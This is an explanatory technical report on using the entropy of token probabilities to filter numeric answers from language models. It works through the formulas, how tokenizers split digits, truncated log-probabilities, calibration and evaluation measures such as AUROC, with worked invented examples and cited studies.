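# Entropy as a confidence filter for numeric answers from large language models

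## What is the entropy of a generated number, and how does it become a filter?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time. Before each piece, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. When it writes a number, it may put nearly all the probability on one digit or split it evenly between two, and the printed digits don't show which. Entropy, a quantity from information theory, measures how widely the probabilities are spread. An entropy filter computes the entropy of an answer and accepts the answer if the entropy is low. Otherwise it rejects the answer or sends it for checking.

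Such a filter is useful because language models often give a wrong answer when they could have declined to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often this happens. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark has 3,000 open-answer questions on business, law, health, software engineering and other fields, and a model may decline any of them. The firm divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct (wrong, partial or declined) and calls the result the hallucination rate. It interprets this rate as a model's tendency to guess when it does not know.

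The rates differ widely among leading models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, the firm reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, against 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum reasoning effort. Three weeks later, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest share of correct answers among all models, so a model with wide knowledge can evidently still have a high rate.

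The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of all answers are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so its 11% rate applies to the other 42% and comes to fewer than 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. For Claude Opus 5.5, the firm gives a net score of 48, on a scale where right answers add and wrong ones subtract. Together with the 50% rate, that implies roughly 65 right and 17 wrong answers per 100 questions. A filter would have to find those 17 among the 82 answers given. The rate is limited evidence here because it counts a wrong answer the same whether the model split its probability among several answers or put almost all of it on the error. Entropy is high in the first case and low in the second, so only the first is easy to catch. The questions also cover facts in general, not only numbers.

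### Tokens and their probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or groups of digits. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Mistral Small 3.1, a model with openly available weights, has 131,072. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. This distribution depends on the question and on every token written so far, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. If a model writes 427 digit by digit, the probability of 427 is the probability of 4, times the probability of 2 given the 4, times the probability of 7 given the 42.

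Multiplying many probabilities soon gives numbers too small to handle comfortably, so software adds their logarithms instead. This report uses natural logarithms throughout, so a token's log-probability is 0 if its probability is 1, −0.693 if its probability is 0.5 and −3.912 if its probability is 0.02.

The software then picks a token from the distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampled decoding draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides the raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature near zero puts almost all the probability on the top token, and a very high one makes all tokens about equally likely.

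Temperature is usually only a small danger to an entropy filter. A low enough temperature would make every distribution look certain if the log-probabilities came from temperature-scaled scores. However, Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* that OpenAI's programming interface and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically return log-probabilities from the unscaled scores, whatever temperature picked the token. Temperature still affects which answer the model generates, and therefore the later distributions. Anyone building a filter needs to know which kind of log-probability their software returns before comparing entropies across settings.

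### The formula, and 427 worked through

Token entropy is the spread of one next-token distribution:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The sum runs over every token $i$ that could come next, and $p_i$ is its probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Some authors use base-2 logarithms, which give bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when all candidates are equally likely. For ten equally likely digits it is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give an example between these extremes, using a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. With probabilities of 0.6 for "raise", 0.3 for "cut" and 0.1 for "hold", the entropy is 0.90 nats.

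Now take a number. Someone asks a model for 7 × 61, and the model writes 427, which is right, one digit at a time. For the first digit it gave 4 a probability of 0.98 and 3 a probability of 0.02. For the second it gave 2 and 3 a probability of 0.5 each. For the third it gave 7 a probability of 1. (The figures are invented, and tidier than real ones.) The three token entropies are:

$$H_1 = -(0.98 \ln 0.98 + 0.02 \ln 0.02) = 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098$$

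$$H_2 = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5) = 0.693$$

$$H_3 = -(1 \ln 1) = 0$$

Mean token entropy is the average of the token entropies over a stated set of positions. For the three digits, it is (0.098 + 0.693 + 0) / 3 = 0.264 nats, and the maximum token entropy is 0.693 nats.

At the first digit, the unlikely 3 has only a fiftieth of the probability but contributes about four fifths of the entropy, so unlikely digits matter more than their probabilities suggest. The zero entropy at the last digit means only that 7 was certain to follow 42, and doesn't show that the whole number is right. The model might have been equally sure of a 7 after 43, which would have produced the wrong answer, 437.

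Moslonka and colleagues call the same average, over all the tokens of a response, the entropy production rate. They compute it in bits, in which the 427 example would score 0.380. They are concerned that commercial providers seldom reveal the whole distribution. A provider may return log-probabilities for only the most probable tokens at each step, up to 20 in OpenAI's case, so the sum has to stop there. To measure what this omits, they examined 180,000 tokens from Mistral Small 3.1. For the median token, the candidates below the top ten had a combined probability of less than 0.0001. Their set-up allowed only the top 50 tokens, so the missing entropy is greatest if that probability is spread evenly over the other 40. The loss is then about 0.0013 nats, which is negligible beside the example's 0.264. Truncating the sum always makes the model look more certain than it was, and the error is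 larger for flatter distributions.

Some providers don't reveal token probabilities. Pesaranghader and Li describe two ways to estimate entropy without them. One is to generate repeatedly and count how often each token comes next. The other is to compute the entropy of the finished text with a separate open model. The second method takes less computation, but it measures the open model's uncertainty, which can differ from the original model's wherever their training differed.

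### Entropy against the probability of the chosen token

Entropy and the log-probability of the chosen token are related but can differ greatly on a single answer, although people often treat them as interchangeable. The negative log-probability of a token is its surprisal, which is large for improbable tokens. Token entropy is the average surprisal over all possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so it does not depend on which token the decoder picked.

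At the first digit of 427, the entropy is 0.098 and the surprisal of the 4 is 0.020. If sampling had instead drawn the 3, which had a one-in-fifty chance, the surprisal would be 3.912 but the entropy would still be 0.098. A filter based only on the entropy at that position would rate the 3 as a confident choice, even though the model gave it a low probability. Greedy decoding avoids this problem because it always picks the most likely digit.

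Entropy can also differ when surprisal is the same. If the chosen digit has a probability of 0.5 and a single rival has the other 0.5, surprisal and entropy are both 0.693. If that other half is instead spread evenly over the nine remaining digits, surprisal stays at 0.693 but entropy rises to 1.792. Entropy therefore distinguishes a choice between two equally likely candidates from a favourite with nine weak rivals, while the chosen token's log-probability does not.

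Perplexity is the exponential of the mean surprisal of the tokens the model wrote. For 427, the surprisals are 0.020, 0.693 and 0, so their mean is 0.238 and the perplexity is 1.27. Like surprisal, perplexity depends only on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, so it doesn't reflect how the remaining probability was spread.

"The entropy of an answer" can also mean the spread of the distribution over complete final answers, which this report calls answer-level entropy. It is usually estimated by sampling several answers to one question and counting how often each occurs. If four out of five samples agree, as in an example from Pesaranghader and Li, the answer-level entropy is 0.50 nats.

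### From a score to a decision

A threshold turns the entropy score into a filter. If the rule accepts any number with a mean token entropy of at most 0.3 nats, 427 passes. If the limit is 0.2 nats, it fails, and a person, a calculator or a second run of the model has to check it. If the rule instead limits the maximum token entropy to 0.5 nats, the 50/50 split at the tens digit is enough to reject the answer, whatever the mean. The choice of which positions to include, and whether to use the mean or the maximum, can therefore reverse the outcome for the same three distributions.

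Evidence for the general idea predates today's chatbots. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, trained a small network to turn Wikipedia tables into sentences, ranked the sentences by average token entropy, and had people check three slices of 5% each. The share of sentences faithful to their tables was 99.0% in the lowest-entropy slice, 78.9% in the middle slice, and 41.3% in the highest. The same pattern held for single words in four image-captioning models. One of them, a Transformer (the design behind today's language models), wrote a wrong verb 3% of the time at the lowest entropies and 44% at the highest.

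The differences are large, but the systems were far weaker than current ones, and the comparison left out most of the sentences between the slices. Xiao and Wang also note that errors are not mathematically guaranteed to rise steadily with entropy. Some of the spread in probability comes from unsuitable tokens becoming more likely, and some comes from having several suitable tokens to choose from.

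### How to tell a good filter from a bad one

Eight invented answers illustrate the usual measures. They are sorted by mean token entropy, and answer E has the same entropy as the 427 example. In each row, the last two columns show the result of setting the threshold just high enough to include that answer.

| Answer | Mean token entropy (nats) | Correct? | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
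| A | 0.020 | yes | 12.5% | 100% |
| B | 0.050 | yes | 25% | 100% |
| C | 0.080 | no | 37.5% | 67% |
| D | 0.150 | yes | 50% | 75% |
| E | 0.264 | yes | 62.5% | 80% |
| F | 0.410 | no | 75% | 67% |
| G | 0.550 | yes | 87.5% | 71% |
| H | 0.900 | no | 100% | 62.5% |

Coverage is the share of answers that the filter accepts, and accuracy among accepted answers is the share of those that are correct. The two need to be reported together, because a filter can raise accuracy by accepting almost nothing. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter accepts five of the eight answers, and four of those five are correct. That raises accuracy from 62.5% without a filter to 80%, but the filter also rejects G, which is correct.

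Tightening the threshold can lower accuracy. At 0.1, the filter keeps only A, B and C, and accuracy drops from 80% to 67%. The stricter threshold removes correct answers but keeps C, a wrong answer with low entropy. Removing C requires a threshold below 0.08, which leaves only A and B.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes the ranking without depending on any one threshold. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table has five correct answers and three wrong ones (C, F and H), which makes 15 pairs. Two of the correct answers have lower entropy than C, four have lower entropy than F, and all five have lower entropy than H. That makes 11 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.73. A random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would give 1. AUROC depends only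 on the order of the answers, so it is the same whether entropy is measured in nats or bits.

For the same reason, a good AUROC does not guarantee that the accepted answers are accurate. Suppose the questions get harder and every wrong answer in the table appears four times instead of once. The AUROC is still 0.73, but the filter at 0.3 now accepts four correct answers and four copies of C, so the accuracy of the accepted answers falls from 80% to 50%. Anyone relying on those answers needs to know the accuracy at a stated coverage, on questions about as hard as their own. AUROC is better suited to comparing two scores on the same set of answers.

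Calibration is a separate property of probabilities. A system is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Mean token entropy is not a probability, so 0.264 nats cannot be well or badly calibrated until someone converts it into one, for instance by fitting a curve to answers already marked right or wrong. The model does directly assign the text 427 a probability of 0.98 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.49, and we can check whether answers with that probability are right about half the time.

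A common summary is the expected calibration error. In Pesaranghader and Li's description, you sort answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers. A bin with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 has a gap of 0.17. They recommend the measure because entropy stays low when a model is confidently wrong. It can show that a model is overconfident overall, but it requires answers already known to be right or wrong and describes them only as a group, so it cannot pick out answer C.

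A system can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to rank right answers above wrong ones. If it gave each of the eight answers a 62.5% probability, its calibration would be perfect, because five of the eight are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and no threshold could separate any right answer from a wrong one.

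## Which tokens should be averaged, and what is special about digits?

Language models rarely answer with only a number, so computing a mean token entropy requires choosing which tokens to average. *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* (Minut, Dewidar and Masi, 2026) gives a typical example. The question is how many eggs a farmer's 12 chickens will lay in 5 days if each lays 2 eggs a day. The reply restates the three figures, multiplies 12 × 2 × 5, gives 120 and mentions the 5 days again. Replacing 120 with 470 makes the reply wrong, although every other token stays the same.

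### Whole reply, final answer or digits

A mean over the whole reply gives the digits of an answer such as 120 no more weight than the words around them, and words tend to have higher entropy. In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured about 0.1 nats for digits and 0.3 to 0.5 nats for other tokens in the output of a model with standard training. There are usually several good ways to phrase a sentence, but only one right digit for each place in a sum. Moslonka and colleagues therefore warn that their whole-response average can cause false alarms by rising when the model is uncertain about style, especially at the start of a reply.

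An invented 50-token reply shows how the entropy of the words can hide uncertainty about a digit. The reply consists of a three-digit answer and 47 words and punctuation marks, which have an average entropy of 0.4 nats and a maximum of 1.5. In one version the model is certain of all three digits, and in the other it splits its probability evenly between two candidates for one of them.

| Score | All digits certain | One digit split 50/50 |
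|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole reply | 0.376 | 0.390 |
| Maximum over the whole reply | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean over the three digits | 0 | 0.231 |
| Maximum over the three digits | 0 | 0.693 |

The doubtful digit adds only 0.014 nats to the mean entropy over the whole reply. Slightly freer wording that raised the entropy of the other tokens from 0.40 to 0.42 would add 0.019. The digit doesn't affect the maximum over the whole reply, because one word has a higher entropy.

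Narrowing the span often helps. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) defined the exact answer tokens as those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct, and used a language model to locate them. It scored responses by the raw scores of their tokens, not by entropy. On maths questions answered by Llama 3 8B Instruct, the lowest raw score in the whole response gave an AUROC of 0.75, and the lowest among the exact answer tokens gave 0.89. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the same change raised the AUROC from 0.51, about chance, to 0.71. When the raw scores were averaged instead, narrowing raised Llama's AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80 but lowered Mistral's from 0.55 to 0.51. On Winobias, a test of how models resolve pronouns, narrowing brought no gain for either model. Both models are small and now old, and raw scores are not probabilities, so the size of the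 gain may not carry over to entropy.

Averaging over every digit in the reply is a poor substitute for finding the answer and averaging over its digits. The reply about the chickens contains 12 digits, and only three of them belong to the final answer, 120. Most of the others repeat numbers from the question, so their entropy is probably close to zero, which lowers the mean.

Averaging entropy over only the digits of the answer can miss relevant uncertainty. If a model assigns similar probabilities to 427 million and 427 billion, the uncertainty is in the word after the digits. With 427 and 4270, it is in the token after the 7, which could be a zero, a space or a full stop. Minus signs, decimal points and percent signs matter just as much, and all of these tokens fit Orgad and colleagues' definition because changing any of them changes whether the answer is correct. A sensible span therefore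 runs from the sign to the unit and includes the token that ends the number.

Entropy measured over the answer tokens can miss uncertainty from earlier steps, even when the answer span is well chosen. Suppose a model computing 12 × 2 × 5 splits its probability for the first product between 24 and 26, then writes 26. It can then assign almost all its probability to 130 as the final answer, because 26 × 5 is 130.

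*The First Token Knows* (2026) proposes scoring only the first token of the answer that carries content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and lead-ins such as "Answer:". If the whole answer is one token, the score covers all of it. If the model writes 427 digit by digit, the score covers only the 4 and misses an even split between 2 and 3 at the tens digit. How much the choice of tokens matters therefore depends on how the model's tokenizer splits numbers.

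### How tokenizers split a number

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a body of text. Without a special rule for numbers, this method splits them arbitrarily. Singh and Strouse (2024) explain in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. They found this scheme in GPT-3 and Claude 2.1. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama used one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits.

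Tokens of up to three digits became common. Levy and Geva (2024) report in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, and they call this the usual choice for models of that time.

The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. People usually group digits from the right, writing 8,302,080. Because no token in that vocabulary mixes digits with commas, a user can force grouping from the right, into 8, 302 and 080, by typing the commas.

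Grouping digits into tokens changes the entropy score even if the model's uncertainty stays the same. If the rare 3 in first place always leads to 327 in the earlier 427 example, the model gives 427 and 437 a probability of 0.49 each and 327 a probability of 0.02. Written digit by digit, 427 has a mean token entropy of 0.264 nats. As a single token, it has an entropy of 0.777 nats. A filter with a limit of 0.3 nats would accept the answer from a digit-by-digit model and reject it from a single-token model, although both assign the same probabilities to the same three numbers.

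### Mean, sum or maximum

Adding the token entropies instead of averaging them largely removes this discrepancy. By the chain rule for entropy, the entropy of a complete number equals the sum of the expected entropies of its tokens:

$$H(\text{number}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}\left[H_t\right]$$

Here $H_t$ is the token entropy at position $t$, and the expectation is over everything the model might have written before that position. In the example, the first digit contributes 0.098 nats. The second contributes 0.693 nats if the first digit was a 4, which happens 98% of the time, so its expected contribution is 0.679. The total is 0.777, the same as for the single token. For the answer the model actually wrote, the token entropies sum to 0.791. The average of such sums over many sampled answers approaches the exact figure, provided that the software samples from the same probabilities it uses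 to compute the entropy.

Summed entropy grows with the length of the number. Ten digits at 0.1 nats each add up to 1 nat, more than the 0.69 nats of a single digit split evenly between two candidates. The mean corrects for length but can obscure uncertainty about a single digit. If a model is certain of seven digits in an eight-digit total and split evenly between two candidates for the other, the mean is 0.087 nats. Years have the same problem on a smaller scale, since the first two digits of a recent year are easy to get right even if the model has learned little about the event.

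The maximum token entropy picks out a single doubtful digit however long the number is. But it also lets one odd position decide the whole score, and a longer text is more likely to contain one. Moslonka and colleagues therefore use a supervised score that adds the largest entropy contributions in the response to the average ones, with weights fitted to answers already marked right or wrong. *BEACON* (2026) keeps more detail by using the mean, maximum, variance and skewness of token entropy as separate features, along with the share of tokens that have high entropy. That share helps distinguish doubt spread through a response from doubt confined to a few places, often names or numbers.

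How strongly a score should react to its worst token is an empirical question. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) describes a method that uses probabilities instead of entropy, averaging the confidence of each pair of neighbouring words and scoring a response by its least confident pair. If one word has a confidence of 0.01 and its neighbour 0.99, the ordinary average is 0.50 and the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 0.10. Switching from the ordinary to the geometric mean lowered the AUROC by about 20 points on 899 responses from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from supplied documents. A score dominated by one improbable word evidently worked badly there. This result is only weak evidence against using the maximum token entropy for a three-digit answer, because such an answer contains no harmless words to trigger a false alarm and a single wrong digit makes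 the number wrong.

### What truncation loses

When an interface returns only the top K probabilities, there are at least three ways to handle the rest. Moslonka and colleagues leave it out. *The First Token Knows* takes the top 100 probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. Singh and Strouse, who had only the top five, used the fact that no hidden token can be more probable than the last visible one. Each hidden token therefore has a surprisal of at least $-\ln p_K$, which gives a lower bound on the true entropy:

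$$H \;\geq\; -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i \;-\; \Big(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\Big) \ln p_K$$

The three methods agree when the model has only a few candidates and diverge when it has many. The examples below are invented.

| Distribution | Visible | True entropy | Rest left out | Rescaled | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 427, 437 and 327, as above | top 5 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.777 |
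| Ten equally likely digits | top 5 | 2.303 | 1.151 | 1.609 | 2.303 |
| 1,000 equally likely three-digit tokens | top 20 | 6.908 | 0.138 | 2.996 | 6.908 |

In the last row, the model spreads its probability evenly over all the candidates, yet the answer scores only 0.138 nats if the software ignores the hidden tokens, and would pass a limit of 0.2. This is an extreme case of a problem specific to grouped digits. When each digit is its own token, the top ten tokens usually cover every digit, but there are a thousand possible three-digit tokens, and 20 probabilities may cover only a small part of the distribution. A simple safeguard is to add up the visible probabilities and reject the answer if the total is well short of 1.

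Moslonka and colleagues' finding that truncation loses almost nothing needs qualifying for the same reason. It describes the median token in ordinary question answering, where a few candidates hold nearly all the probability. They also found, on trivia questions answered by Falcon 3 10B, that their detector stopped improving once it had the top eight to ten candidates. Neither result covers a hard calculation written in three-digit tokens.

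Rescaling entropy can understate uncertainty about digits. *The First Token Knows* divides the entropy by ln K, with K = 100, and subtracts the result from 1, so a certain token scores 1 and a uniform distribution over the top 100 tokens scores 0. Ten equally likely digits score 0.5, because ln 10 is half of ln 100, even though this is the greatest possible uncertainty when only single digits compete.

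### Right answers with high entropy

Singh and Strouse tested how the grouping of digits into tokens affects accuracy and entropy when a model adds numbers. They ran most of their experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, with greedy decoding and eight solved examples in the prompt. Each number had seven to nine digits. With the default grouping from the left, the model got 75.6% of 90 problems right. With commas that forced grouping from the right, it got 97.8%. Other separators, such as # or a space, worked about as well as commas, so the improvement came from the grouping rather than from the familiar look of numbers with commas.

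Misaligned tokens probably explain the difference. In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping digits from the left splits the inputs into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, but the answer into 118|315|36. Because the answer is one digit longer, none of its tokens covers the same places as an input token. Grouping from the right gives 8|302|080 and 3|529|456 for the inputs and 11|831|536 for the answer, so the tokens line up.

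A larger test of 1,300 problems fits this explanation. When the answer was longer than both inputs and the digits were grouped from the left, accuracy fell to 8.25%. In the wrong answers, the first three digits, which form the first token, were always right, and the fourth was almost always wrong.

| Problems | Grouping | Share correct | Entropy when right (nats) | Entropy when wrong (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
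| Answer longer than both inputs | from the left | 8.25% | 2.061 | 2.066 |
| Answer as long as one of the inputs | from the left | 94% | about 0.03 | about 0.45 |
| All lengths | from the right | 98% | about 0.03 | about 0.45 |

These entropies are lower bounds computed from the top five tokens. The figures above 2 appear to describe the second token of the answer, since Singh and Strouse compare them with 2.303 nats, the entropy of a random guess among ten tokens. They suggest that the model had the last two digits of that token right and was more or less guessing its first digit, which is the fourth digit of the whole number. In about half of the wrong answers, the correct token was among the top five, as random guessing would predict. The few right answers in this group were therefore mostly lucky, and their entropy was as high as that of the wrong answers.

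In nearly all the remaining errors, a single digit was off by one. It was usually the last digit of a token, which receives any carry from the next token. The correct token was always the second most likely. An entropy of 0.45 nats fits a distribution in which two candidates hold most of the probability and one is somewhat more likely than the other.

With grouping from the left, accuracy over all 1,300 problems was about 67%. Entropy was high for the 400 problems whose answers were longer than both inputs, so a filter could easily reject them, which would raise accuracy to 94% at a coverage of 69%. Among those 400, however, entropy could not be used to separate the 33 right answers from the rest. It identified a type of problem that the model handled badly rather than individual mistakes.

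A filter that scored only the first token would have failed completely, because that token was always right. Averaging over the whole number would have weakened the signal without losing it. If the other two tokens each had an entropy of 0.03 nats, the mean for the three would be about 0.7.

These models are long out of date. The effect of grouping persisted in two later versions of GPT-3.5, shrank in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and grew again in the preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume to be a smaller model. Larger models seem to be less affected by awkward grouping. But the same sum can still get a very different entropy depending on whether its digits are separated by commas, so a threshold tuned on one format needs to be tested again on the other.

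### Training can change digit entropy without changing accuracy much

Digit entropy also depends on the model's training. Zheng and colleagues compared several loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimize, using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, by default. The standard loss rewards probability on the correct token and led to the digit entropy of about 0.1 nats mentioned above. Number Token Loss also penalizes probability on wrong digits, with a larger penalty for digits further from the right one, and it lowered the entropy sharply. DIST²Loss trains the model towards a target that gives some probability to nearby digits. The target's entropy is between 0.65 and 1.07 nats, depending on the digit, and the trained model's digit entropy rose above 1 nat. The entropy of other tokens stayed between 0.3 and 0.5 nats throughout.

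Accuracy averaged over seven maths benchmarks was 52.8% with the standard loss, 53.8% with Number Token Loss and 53.1% with DIST²Loss. Digit entropy can therefore rise tenfold with little change in accuracy. A limit of 0.3 nats would accept the average digit from one of these models and reject that from another, so no single cut-off in nats works for every model. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how well entropy ranks right answers above wrong ones within each model, and the averages don't show this.

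Zheng and colleagues' Digit Entropy Loss lowers digit entropy while steering probability towards the correct digit. It reached 55.4%. They point out that minimizing entropy alone has a trivial solution, because the model can become certain of any digit, right or wrong.

### Doubt between 427 and 527

Entropy depends only on the probabilities of the tokens, not on their meaning. Suppose a model splits its probability evenly between 427 and 527. The first digit has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the other two have none, so the mean is 0.231. If the split is instead between 427 and 428, the last digit has an entropy of 0.693 and the mean is the same. The sum and the maximum are also the same, as is the entropy if each number is a single token. But choosing the wrong candidate gives an error of 100 in the first case and 1 in the second.

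This matters more because models often make large errors, whereas a person estimating a total mostly makes small ones. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000, and found that most errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. Across sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of errors affected a single digit, often not the last. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which makes 833, a model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. GPT-4o made the same kind of error on sums long enough to be difficult for it.

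Llama 3 writes each of these totals as one token, so the pattern doesn't come from writing numbers digit by digit. Levy and Geva trace it to how the model stores numbers internally. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read numbers from the model's activations. Probes that read each digit separately recovered the complete number 91% of the time, while probes that read the value as a whole almost always failed. When they altered the stored hundreds digit, the output changed exactly as intended in 15% of cases and came close in 47%, so digit-by-digit storage probably explains only part of the pattern.

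*The Shape of Addition* (2026) attributes most addition errors to wrong carries, in which the model still encodes the correct sum for a column of digits but adds the wrong amount from the column to its right. A minority of errors may come from the column sums. Singh and Strouse had found that problems with more carries were no harder for GPT-3.5. The two findings are compatible, since a model can get most carries right and still make most of its errors on carries. A wrong carry changes a digit only slightly, but a change of 1 in the thousands place makes the answer wrong by 1,000.

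Digits in higher places are no more likely to be right on word problems either. In Zheng and colleagues' test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model with standard training got the units digit right 66.8% of the time and the thousands digit 66.4%.

To account for the size of an error, a filter could weight the digits by place. Digit Entropy Loss does this during training, with weights of 5, 3 and 1 for hundreds, tens and units. Applied to entropy, the same weights would give 0.385 nats for a model split evenly between 427 and 527, and 0.077 for one split evenly between 427 and 428. Zheng and colleagues tested the weights only as part of a training loss, where they raised average accuracy from 55.1% to 55.4%. Place weights can also exaggerate the likely error near round numbers. A model split evenly between 399 and 400 would score 0.385 because all the entropy is in the hundreds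 digit, although the candidates differ by 1.

The standard deviation of the candidate values, weighted by their probabilities, is a better measure of the possible error. It is 50 for an even split between 427 and 527, and 0.5 for one between 427 and 428 or between 399 and 400. Computing it requires probabilities for complete numbers, which can come from a single number token or from repeated sampling. In an exact calculation, plain entropy is enough, because 428 is as wrong as 527 when the answer is 427. The standard deviation is more useful for an estimate such as a city's population, where an error of 100,000 may matter but an error of 1 does not.

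### One value, several spellings

Entropy can also be high when there is no doubt about the value. A model asked for the probability of heads might write 0.5, 1/2 or 50%. Suppose these have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 respectively, and each digit or symbol is one token. The first token is then 0, 1 or 5, with an entropy of 1.089 nats, and the remaining tokens follow with certainty. Each version has three tokens, so the mean entropy is 0.363 nats for all three. A filter with an upper limit of 0.3 nats on mean entropy would reject the answer, even though every version is correct.

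Ignoring non-digit tokens doesn't help, because all three versions begin with a digit. Thousands separators similarly split the probability between 1000 and 1,000 at the second token, and optional rounding splits it between 0.33 and 0.333 where the number may end. The easiest remedy is to specify the format in the prompt, including the unit and the number of decimal places, so that the model has fewer ways to write the same answer. The alternative is to sample several answers and group equal values before computing the entropy.

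## Why should low entropy mean a correct answer, and when does it not?

Entropy is calculated only from the probabilities a model assigns, so nothing in the formula connects it to correctness, which depends on arithmetic or on facts about the world. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods rely on the link between entropy and correctness without explaining why it should exist. Calibration would explain it, because a calibrated model's probabilities match its chances of being right.

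### What calibration would guarantee

If a model's distribution over complete answers is calibrated, its most probable answer is right with that answer's probability, $p_{\max}$. Sampling is usually less accurate. The model writes answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and that answer is right with probability $p_i$, so the expected accuracy of a sampled answer is $\sum p_i^2$.

Under calibration, low answer-level entropy guarantees a minimum accuracy:

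$$p_{\max} \;\geq\; \sum_i p_i^2 \;\geq\; e^{-H}$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no $p_i$ exceeds $p_{\max}$. The right-hand inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, and the average of $\ln p_i$ is $-H$. A calibrated model is therefore right at least 90% of the time when its entropy is 0.1 nats, and at least 50% of the time when its entropy is 0.69 nats.

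Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets a limit in the other direction. If there are $M$ possible answers and the chosen one is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$H \;\leq\; h(P_e) + P_e \ln(M-1), \qquad h(x) = -x \ln x - (1-x)\ln(1-x)$$

The uncertainty about the right answer is at most the sum of two uncertainties: whether the chosen answer is right and, if it isn't, which of the others is. High entropy therefore sets a minimum error rate, however the model picks its answer.

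Between these limits, entropy does not determine accuracy, even with perfect calibration. The table shows four invented distributions.

| Distribution over answers | Entropy (nats) | Accuracy of the most probable answer | Accuracy of a sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on each of two answers | 0.693 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 0.86 on one, 0.14 spread evenly over eight others | 0.696 | 86% | 74.2% |
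| 0.8 on one, 0.2 spread evenly over eight others | 0.916 | 80% | 64.5% |
| 0.49 on 427, 0.49 on 437, 0.02 on 327 | 0.777 | 49% | 48.1% |

The top two rows have almost the same entropy, but one answer is right 50% of the time and the other 86%. With nine possible answers, these are the lowest and highest accuracies possible at that entropy. With 1,000 possible answers, the range is wider, and an answer with an entropy of 0.69 can be right 93% of the time. Entropy can also rank a less accurate answer above a more accurate one. A filter with a limit of 0.8 nats would accept the answer that is right 50% of the time and reject the one that is right 80% of the time.

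If the model's probabilities were calibrated, the best filter would use the probability of the answer. Entropy would approximate that probability well when entropy is very low or very high, and poorly in between.

### What the token entropies estimate

These guarantees concern the entropy of the whole answer, but software usually supplies token entropies. By the chain rule given earlier, the sum of the token entropies along an answer sampled at temperature 1 is an unbiased estimate of the whole answer's entropy, although a single estimate can be far off. Suppose a model writes a three-digit number that starts with 1 with probability 0.6 and with 2 with probability 0.4. After a 1, the other two digits are certain. After a 2, all ten digits are equally likely in both places. The token entropies add up to 0.673 nats for a number that starts with 1 and 5.278 nats for one that starts with 2. Neither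 sum equals the exact entropy of the answer, which is their weighted average, 2.515 nats.

Greedy decoding always writes the 1, so it always gives 0.673 nats, about a quarter of the true entropy. In other cases, the figure it gives is too high. This figure measures uncertainty along one path and may still be a useful score, but it does not estimate the entropy of the answer.

Changing the temperature changes how often the model takes each path. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in the example starts with 1 about 69% of the time, and the average sum of the original token entropies falls to 2.09 nats.

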